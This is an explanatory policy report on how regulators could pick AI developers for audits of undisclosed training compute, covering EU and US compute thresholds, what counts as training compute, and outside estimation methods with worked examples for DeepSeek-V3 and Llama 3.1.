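# Choosing Which AI Developers to Audit for Undisclosed Training Compute, and How Risk Signals Are Gamed

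## Training-compute thresholds and the problem of choosing whom to audit

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOPS, by contrast, usually means operations per second, a measure of speed. Several laws impose duties on developers of models whose training compute exceeds a set total, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York.

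An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a large training run. At that rate, one chip would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would need about 29 days. The same 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Developers count their own training compute and usually report it too. An authority that doubts the declared compute (the figure that a developer reports or publishes) can carry out a compute audit, which checks the figure against records, hardware or staff testimony, using access that the public does not have. No authority can audit every developer, so it has to choose among them using whatever it can learn from outside.

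### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric because it correlates with models' capabilities and risks. Developers can calculate it early because they plan the training run and secure the chips in advance, whereas they can't test capabilities until they have a model. Outsiders can also verify it. The paper recommends using high training compute to identify models that need further scrutiny to determine whether they are dangerous.

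The claim that training compute can be verified is the one that matters most to an auditor, but so far it is mostly a claim about what is possible. Large training runs fill buildings with chips, use a lot of electricity and leave logs, so the evidence exists, but regulators have very little experience collecting it.

Critics think compute is a poor proxy. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* objects that factors other than compute affect capability, that factors other than capability affect risk, and that FLOP is itself a limited measure. Cohere trains models and so has a stake in the rules, but the objections don't depend on who makes them. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, so over time developers can build more capable models below a fixed threshold. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of another and usually stronger one, lets a developer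 acquire capability that came from someone else's compute. The harm a model does also depends on who uses it and what tools they connect it to, which an operation count doesn't measure.

These objections matter to different degrees when choosing whom to audit. If compute is a bad guide to risk, the legislature set the threshold in the wrong place, but a developer has still either crossed it or not. The loose link between compute and capability causes more practical difficulty, because an outsider looking at a surprisingly good model cannot easily tell whether the developer used more compute than it declared or just used it better. The unit of measurement is also a problem for the auditor, because two honest engineers can count the compute in the same training run and get different totals.

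### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, into two tiers. All "providers" (roughly, the developers) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the computation used in training, though providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless their model is in the upper tier. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm through, for instance, cyber offence, chemical and biological incidents or loss of control. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents.

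Models usually qualify for the upper tier because of their training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs in that tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act's definition of a FLOP as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which leaves some room for argument about what to count.

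Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger can come well before training ends. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose that developers notify when they commit resources to the main training run. They also want clearer rules on how certain a developer must be that it will pass the threshold. A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the upper tier.

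The same article also covers models whose providers have not notified the Commission. If the Commission becomes aware that such a model presents systemic risk, it may designate the model itself. The criteria for designation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data set, and training compute. Compute can be indicated indirectly, for example by the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. The Commission can therefore bring a model under the upper-tier duties without establishing its exact FLOP count. Fining a provider for failing to notify is harder, at least when the duty rests only on the model having passed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission then has to show that it did.

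Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may also send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must state the facts and reasons, and may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of them (*Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025, reproduced by Springlex), so at least 31 experts would have to agree to send one.

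The Commission can then use Article 91 to request the provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which can include training records. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, with access to its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to help. But the AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, but only those already in the upper tier. If a provider has kept a model out of that tier by under-reporting, the Commission must therefore start with a written request.

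Article 101 sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent infringements at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The same maximum covers misleading answers to an information request and refusal of access for an evaluation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for those last two, but the text of Article 101 has no such tier. A lower ceiling could weaken deterrence, because a developer with something to hide might find it cheaper to obstruct the auditor than to let the auditor find it.

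The European Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. In a notice on the change, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. It used one of those powers in late August, when it sent its first formal information requests, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

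The 10^25 threshold is disputed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", which leaves the timing to its discretion. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews instead. The July text kept the threshold at 10^25. If it stays there, auditors will have a growing number of declarations to check, many of them for models well behind the frontier. Raising it would reduce that number, but developers just under the new threshold would have the same incentive to understate their compute as those just under the old one.

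### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law does not require developers to file a FLOP count or submit to an outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature rewrote to follow the Californian law closely, also uses 10^26 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

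Under-reporting is harder to detect under California's rules than under the EU's. An EU provider that passes the threshold must notify the Commission and provide supporting information, which can be checked. A Californian developer that decides its model falls short of 10^26 doesn't follow the rules for covered developers, so it can under-report without putting a false number on the public record.

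### Suspicion and proof

The authority must therefore choose whom to audit, because it supervises many developers and has few people who could audit any of them. Christoph describes the EU unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, and cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU expand to at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The authority relies on figures from the developers it supervises, and it cannot watch training happen. A finished model doesn't contain a record of the compute used to train it. Two models with the same architecture and number of parameters have files of the same size, even if one was trained on five times as much data and so used about five times the compute. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, outsiders can't test its outputs either.

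The authority is looking for undisclosed training compute, meaning compute that should count towards a threshold but that the developer has not reported, whether deliberately, by mistake or because it reads the rules differently. Larger omissions are easier to find. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 0.9 × 10^25 has left out less than a fifth but avoided all the upper-tier duties. Catching it would take a measurement accurate to within a few percent. Rough outside evidence might be enough to single out a developer that declared only a tenth of what it used.

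Screening means using such evidence to decide whom to audit. It relies on risk signals, observable facts that make undisclosed compute more likely without proving it. Screening and auditing need different standards because their mistakes differ in how much harm they do. If screening flags a developer whose declaration is correct (a false positive), the authority wastes some staff time and the developer must answer some questions. If an audit reaches a wrong conclusion, an innocent company may pay 3% of its turnover. So it makes sense to screen on fairly weak evidence, provided that nobody treats the result as a finding. The AI Act already has roughly this structure. The scientific panel needs only a reason to suspect, while a fine requires the Commission to find an intentional or negligent infringement, after giving the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to reply.

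An audit can get closer to proof because the records allow two separate calculations of the same total. The auditor can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they sustained, using job-scheduling logs and cloud or electricity bills. The auditor can also calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed, using the training configuration and the copies of the model saved during training. If the two totals don't match, the records or the declaration must be wrong. This comparison would miss a run that the developer left out of both sets of records, so the auditor also needs an inventory of the developer's chips and an account of what each group of them was doing, and will want to question the engineers.

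European law provides for some of this. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), which sets out how evaluations work, lists access to a model's source code, its weights (the file of trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and allows access equal to that of the provider's own employees. The list is open-ended, but the items on it are those needed to test a finished model. The weights reveal the model's size but little about how much data it was trained on, and the machines that host a model may not be the ones that trained it. Training logs would have to come through an Article 91 request, so the provider would compile the answer. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews with staff or visits to data centres.

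## What counts as undisclosed training compute

An auditor with complete training logs would still have to decide which operations the developer should have declared. Besides the main training run, developers of modern models train trial versions, generate artificial text for the model to learn from, and reuse parts of earlier models. The declared total depends on which of these the developer includes.

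### Four explanations for the same gap

Suppose an outsider estimates that a developer used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and the developer has declared 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. Even if the estimate is right, the gap has four possible explanations.

A developer may conceal compute that it knows it should count. Erben and colleagues, whose study is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish between under-reporting a declared model's compute and failing to declare a model at all. If a model is undeclared, the auditor has no figure to dispute.

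The developer may have made an honest counting mistake. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second when the precision of the numbers halves, so an engineer who uses a chip's 16-bit speed to calculate the total for an 8-bit run can get half the true figure. The standard methods also give different totals. In 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues analysed, estimates based on hardware and estimates based on the model's size and data differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The gap here is a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues accept that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2, and their example of an implausible gap is more than tenfold.

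The developer may have read an unclear rule in a defensible way. In an April 2025 consultation paper (hosted by Open Future, 2025), the Commission listed how to estimate training compute among the concepts it still had to clarify. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, replied that it was unclear how far preparatory steps such as distillation count. The Commission answered many of these questions in its July 2025 guidelines, but these aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

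Finally, the missing compute may not count under the law. In that case the developer has no undisclosed training compute, however large the gap looks from outside.

These explanations call for different responses. Concealment and careless miscounts can both lead to a fine. A dispute about the rules needs a ruling, and if the compute doesn't count, the auditor should close the case. To tell the explanations apart, the auditor needs the developer's working papers. The Commission expects providers to document their estimation method, assumptions and uncertainties, so an honest mistake should be visible in the calculation. A developer that deliberately left something out may have planning documents or budgets that show a larger figure.

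### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the broad rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities, in particular any compute that directly updates its parameters.

Pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data, therefore counts. The Commission also treats any later work the same developer does on the model as part of its development, even after release. A developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 6 × 10^23 in a later update has crossed the threshold and must notify the Commission.

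In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The guidelines' annex on counting doesn't name this technique, but the resulting parameter updates clearly count. The broad rule seems to cover the attempts too, because the training depends on them, even though they don't update anything. Leaving them out could greatly lower the count. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the total. The Commission does exempt the training of auxiliary models, such as a "reward model" that scores the attempts.

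Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more selective set of data, also counts. It often adds little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's large model Llama 3 405B. But they also cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. A company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

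The European Commission's rules for synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, depend on whether the data are public. A developer must count the compute used to generate private data, including samples it rejects, so if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count public synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. It can also leave out failed experiments in generating data if it discards the results. A developer that generates three large batches and trains on one could therefore call the other two failed experiments, while an auditor could call them rejected samples.

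In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the teacher. But the teacher's outputs are a kind of synthetic data, so a developer should presumably count the compute used to produce them, unless the outputs are public.

A developer that merges existing models or starts from one must include the compute that trained them. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for any given input. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, arguing that the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model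 with many slightly smaller ones.

Failed and exploratory runs need not count if their only contribution was what the developer's staff learned from them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, also excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. For a model used only inside the company, the main question is whether the developer must declare it, as discussed in the last case below.

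### The 30% margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total can be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. This covers the developer in the previous section that used 1.1 × 10^25 and declared 9 × 10^24, if it estimated in good faith. A developer that knew the real total couldn't rely on the margin, because the lower figure wouldn't have been its best judgement.

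The margin doesn't raise the threshold, since a developer whose best estimate exceeds 10^25 must still notify. Near the threshold, though, finding more compute than the developer declared doesn't by itself prove a breach of the guidelines. The auditor would also need evidence of what the developer knew or should have known.

### Stricter and looser ways to count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that narrow counting rules invite evasion. They propose seven principles:

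1. Count all the compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system, including data creation, discarded versions and teacher models. This is meant to close the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains an expensive teacher and reports only the cheap student.
2. Exclude free, openly available resources, because records of how others made them are often inconsistent and anyone can use them anyway. A developer could abuse this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it. Regulators might therefore still count anything the developer itself released in, say, the six months before it began work on the new model.
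3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the count doesn't penalise it. The developer would have to justify each exemption.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practically available, for instance when a developer pays to use another company's closed model. Documentation and official guidance on methods would limit the scope for choosing a convenient estimate.
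5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with the calculation for each activity and the reasons for any exemption. This makes it harder to bury a doubtful assumption in a single total.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost. Machine-generated data are cheap but use a lot of compute, while human-written data are expensive and use none, so a developer could stay below a single threshold by swapping one for the other.
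7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, so that new techniques don't escape rules written for old ones.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the distillation loophole with DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. They cite the Commission's draft guidelines to support counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exempt those models and so allow the loophole that worried Casper and colleagues most.

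Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower count, which includes a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself would count, but generating a stock of synthetic text that could train any model would not. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, their work helped inform the guidelines, so a developer that left out reusable synthetic data could cite respectable experts. The defence would still be weak, because it contradicts both the recital and the published guidelines.

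### Whether strict counting discourages safety work

If every operation counts, a developer close to the threshold has a reason to skip training that would make its model safer. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work done only to reduce risk, such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data or fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. The exemption wouldn't cover work that also improves capabilities, and the developer would have to give a rigorous justification that an auditor could check. They admit that the distinction is hard to make and that developers sometimes present capability work as safety work.

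Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because techniques that make a model safer can also make it more capable. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but only if they are purely diagnostic. It counts training a model to refuse requests, because that updates the model's parameters.

The incentive to skip safety training is probably weak for most developers. If fine-tuning for safety takes about 1% of a model's compute, skipping it only helps a developer within about 1% of the threshold. These developers would also gain most from an exemption, so an auditor would have good reason to check their justifications carefully. The incentive would be stronger if safety training used a much larger share of the total compute.

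### One model, several totals

The developer of a hypothetical model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU threshold. In this example, a free, openly available model generated the synthetic data, except where noted in the table.

| Counting rule and assumption | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
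|---|---|---|
| European Commission, synthetic data kept private | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| European Commission, synthetic data publicly accessible | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, synthetic data reusable for other models | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues, with 6 × 10^23 of the reinforcement learning exempt as pure risk reduction | 9.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues, with no exemption, and data from the developer's own teacher, trained with 2 × 10^25 | 3.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

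The chips did the same work on the model in every row, and only in the last row did the developer also train the teacher. An auditor who sees a declared total of 9 × 10^24 can't tell whether the developer left out the synthetic data or published it. An itemised report would show which. The developer might also have counted everything but made a modest error. If the true total is 1.05 × 10^25, any good-faith estimate between about 8.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 falls within the Commission's margin.

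### A small model distilled from another company's large one

Suppose company A trains a large model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Company B uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small one, partly on answers it bought from A's model. Under the Commission's rules, A's training compute doesn't count towards B's total. B should presumably count the compute used to generate the answers if they are private, but it would have to estimate that figure because it can't inspect A's logs. Even if generating the answers took 10^23 FLOP, B's total would be 3.1 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold.

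If the law counted the teacher's training, B would be at 4.3 × 10^25. So would any other company that trained a similar student on A's answers, and A might not tell any of them how much compute it had used. Erben and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to convert the capability a model gains from an outside source into an amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that ignoring the teacher leaves out something that directly affects what a model can do, but under the current rules this doesn't give B any undisclosed compute.

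The principles of Casper and colleagues may not change the result either. They count compute that a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, but B bought answers rather than a training run. The loophole is much clearer when one developer owns both models. Casper and colleagues therefore treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so an auditor would want to check whether A and B are formal partners.

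### A large model that is never released

If a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it only for its own research, the AI Act does not appear to require notification, even though the model is at five times the threshold. The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

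The European Commission says providers should estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run begins, so the duty to notify can arise before there is a model to release. For models already in training or planned when the duties took effect in August 2025, it expected notification from providers that intended to put them on the market. The duty can therefore depend on the developer's plans, which may change and which outsiders can't observe. If the developer always meant to put the model on the market and didn't notify the Commission, it concealed the compute. If it hadn't decided, it may have a defensible reading of the rules. If it never meant to release the model, it probably had nothing to declare.

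The never-released model can also serve as a teacher. Suppose the company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data with it, spends 5 × 10^24 training a student on that data, and sells the student in Europe. The student's total under the guidelines is 7 × 10^24, and neither model appears to require notification. Casper and colleagues would count 5.7 × 10^25. To an outsider, this company would look much like one hiding compute, because it would have a large computing cluster and a model that performs unusually well for its declared total. A compute audit might find no breach, although the Commission could still designate the student if its capabilities were high enough.

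## Estimating a model's training compute from outside

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute with the same two calculations that an auditor would compare. One uses the model's size and the amount of training data, and the other uses the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission offers developers both methods in its guidelines, under the names "architecture-based" and "hardware-based". A developer can take the inputs from its own logs, but an outsider has to find them in technical reports or guess. Both methods mostly measure the main training run, and neither determines which other operations count under the law.

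### From the model's size and its data

The first estimate is a single multiplication:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, about four characters of English on average in Meta's Llama 3 models. The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed in training, which can exceed the size of the data set. If a developer trains a model on the same 5 trillion tokens three times, the count is 15 trillion.

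The 6 is roughly the number of training operations per parameter for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. Some engineers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, but Epoch AI counts them as two, so mixing the conventions produces an error of a factor of 2.

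Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, almost four times the EU threshold.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. The parameters it doesn't use for a given token take up memory but do no arithmetic, so the formula needs the active parameters instead of the total. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens:

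6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold. This mistake is a risk with closed models, because an outsider may hear a rumour about the total size but not the active share.

The formula leaves out some of the work of "attention", the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. That work grows with the length of the passage. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the full training compute for DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion operations per token, against 222 billion from the formula. That would raise the total to 3.7 × 10^24. For Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA publishes a figure that works out at about 2,650 billion operations per token in passages of 8,192 tokens,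 against 2,430 billion from the formula. Using NVIDIA's figure, the total is 4.1 × 10^25. Corrections of around 10% matter only when an estimate is close to a threshold.

The number of training tokens is usually harder to find than the number of parameters, since a model's published weights show only its size. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists two models with 8 billion parameters, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on 36 trillion. Qwen3-8B therefore took about 36 times as much compute to train.

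### From the chips and the hours

The second estimate multiplies four quantities:

Training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in a given number format. For the H100, NVIDIA gives 989 trillion in 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large training runs.

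Developers often publish chips and time already multiplied together. Meta gives 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and its paper reports utilisation of 38–43% in different configurations. At 41%:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about a fifth more than the first method gave. Attention probably explains some of the difference. The hours may also include time lost to breakdowns or training after the main run, whereas the utilisation figures describe the system when it was working. The gap is still smaller than the average factor of 1.4 that Erben and colleagues found between the two methods.

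DeepSeek reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic. Neither difference changes its 16-bit peak. If the chips had run at that peak the whole time, they would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The first method gave 3.3 × 10^24, which implies 33% utilisation, within Epoch AI's normal range.

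The choice of 16-bit speed matters here because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Measured against the 8-bit peak, its utilisation was only about 17%. An outsider who knew the hours but not the size of the model, and who assumed 30–50% utilisation, would estimate between 3.0 × 10^24 and 5.0 × 10^24 with the 16-bit peak, or between 6.0 × 10^24 and 9.9 × 10^24 with the 8-bit peak. The top of the second range is almost at the EU threshold. Using the 8-bit peak would therefore roughly double the total, whereas the wrong peak speed halved it in the previous section's example.

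### What the DeepSeek figures do and don't confirm

The two methods agree, so DeepSeek's published figures for size, data and chip time are consistent with each other. A careless false report could fail this test. If DeepSeek had claimed only 500,000 hours for the same model and data, its chips would have needed to run at about 185% of their 16-bit peak, or 92% of their 8-bit peak, and no large training run gets close to either.

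A false report would pass this check if the developer understated its tokens and its chip hours by the same proportion, because the two methods would then agree on a total that is too low. DeepSeek's two figures also may not be independent. The company says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly 2,664,000 hours, which is the number it reports for pre-training. It may have calculated the hours from the training speed and the number of tokens instead of reading them from logs. In that case, the agreement confirms that the speed is plausible but is almost no evidence of how much data the model processed.

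DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, three times the reported number. At the reported speed, training would have taken the same 2,048 chips about five and a half months instead of less than two. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would have been physically possible, and 45 trillion tokens isn't an absurd amount, since Alibaba used 36 trillion to train a much smaller model. An auditor would need the training logs to rule it out.

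The match also doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent in total. The $6 million budget mentioned earlier ($5.576 million before rounding) is the reported hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, which change or remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes. This excluded work can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which around $500 million went on the final training runs for models it released. This is one estimate for one company in one year, so the ratio may not hold for DeepSeek. Much of the excluded work wouldn't count towards the EU threshold.

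The match also can't rule out hidden hardware. It shows that 2,048 chips could have done the reported work in the reported time, but the calculation would be the same if DeepSeek had owned ten times as many. Outsiders can also overestimate compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of 24,000 chips but used at most 16,000 of them for pre-training, so counting the whole cluster would have overestimated the compute by half.

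### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

Most outside estimates in public debate come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose database covers more than 3,200 AI systems. If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's size and data, because estimating from chips and training time usually requires a guess about utilisation. When the inputs for both methods are missing, it may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known, or work from press reports and a credible range for the number of chips and the length of the run.

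Epoch AI's database doesn't follow the law's definitions. For example, it records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure, so an auditor would have to add the two before comparing the total with a declaration. Its coverage is also patchy. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used Epoch AI's list of notable models to forecast how many models would pass various compute thresholds, but only about 450 entries had compute figures, and new models could take months to appear on the list.

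Epoch AI gives its entries one of three confidence grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval:

- "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate. Epoch AI uses this grade when the developer reports the details, or when the only guess is a narrow one such as utilisation.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10. One of Epoch AI's examples is a model trained for a week on a single chip, whose developers didn't state the number format. That alone could change the answer by a factor of 4.
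- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31, and usually applies when the main inputs are themselves guesses.

GPT-4 shows how loose the grades can be. The documentation uses it as an example of a speculative estimate, based on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A more recent table from Epoch AI lists it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and grades the estimate "Likely". The uncertainty range for either grade includes 10^25 FLOP.

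A more serious limitation for an auditor is that a false figure from a developer would get the same grade as a true one. Epoch AI grades developer-reported figures as confident because there is "little room for error". That makes sense for research on trends, where most developers have no reason to lie, but an auditor is looking for the ones that do.

### Why recent closed models have few estimates

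The same table, which covers models released up to May 2026, has no compute figure for any OpenAI model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 4.7, or for Google's Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro. Many of these entries are still graded "Likely", which can't refer to a compute estimate because there isn't one. The closed models that do have figures include GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26. Both models date from the summer of 2025, and both figures are speculative.

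Estimating a closed model's training compute from outside is hard mainly because developers rarely publish any of the inputs to the calculation. Benchmark comparisons don't fill the gap well, because they need reference models with similar efficiency and known compute, and few exist near the frontier. Reinforcement learning adds another unknown, because outsiders can't count the attempts the model makes during training, which use about 2 operations per active parameter for each token.

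As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some developers have probably passed Grok 4 with models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate, though developers may instead have stopped building larger models.

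Researchers are trying to infer some of the missing inputs from the models themselves. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of parameters in closed models from how much factual knowledge they have. Even a perfect estimate would supply only one of the two inputs for the first formula. For mixture-of-experts models, the method might also estimate total parameters when the formula needs active ones, since these models can presumably store facts in all their parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones.

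### How the errors combine

Suppose an outsider estimates that a model has 100 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each input could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction. If both were off by that much in the same direction, the compute estimate would be off by a factor of 4. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because they will often partly cancel.

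Since the formula multiplies its inputs, the errors combine on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, and independent errors add as squares:

√(0.69² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.98, and e^0.98 ≈ 2.7

The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, which gives the estimate of 6 × 10^24 a range of about 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. That range is too wide to show whether the model passed 10^25. If the factor-of-2 ranges are 90% intervals and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it did is roughly one in five.

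The hardware method is no more precise when its inputs are equally uncertain. If the number of chips is uncertain by a factor of 2, the length of the run by 1.5 and utilisation by 1.3, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3. Not knowing the number format can raise that to about 3. If an outsider could make both estimates independently and both gave 6 × 10^24, combining them would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.9, but the upper end would still be above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25.

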